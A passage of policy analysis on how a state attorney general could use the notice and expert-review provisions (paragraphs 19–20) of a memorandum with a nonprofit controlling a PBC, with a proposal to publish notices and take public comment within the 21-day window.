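Paragraph 20 lets the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review transactions that require notice. The critics' coalition wants an independent valuation before the stock offering, but the attorney general could use paragraph 20 to make the nonprofit pay for it only if the offering triggers paragraph 19. Paragraph 20 also does not require the experts to write a report or the attorney general to publish it.

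If the nonprofit's board decided in 2028 to give up control of the PBC, it would notify the attorney general, who could hire a bank, hear its advice in private and let the 21-day notice period run out. The public might first learn of the change after the board had consented, much as it learned the final terms in October 2025. It would then be too late for the public to object, and people would not know whether the bank had thought the price was fair.

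Twenty-one days is also very little time for a valuation. In Maryland, Blackstone's preliminary report on CareFirst appeared seven months after the company applied to convert. The attorney general has some control over when the 21 days begin, because paragraph 20 treats a notice that lacks required information as "not deemed filed". He could ask for a full valuation of what the nonprofit would give up and argue that the period had not started until he received it.

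The memorandum does not forbid publication and contains no promise to keep notices or experts' reports confidential. Under the regulations it cites, notices may belong in the charity's public file. Bonta or a successor could therefore announce now that the office will post any paragraph 19 notice within a day, with trade secrets removed, and take comments for two weeks. The office would then have about six days to read the comments and decide whether to go to court.
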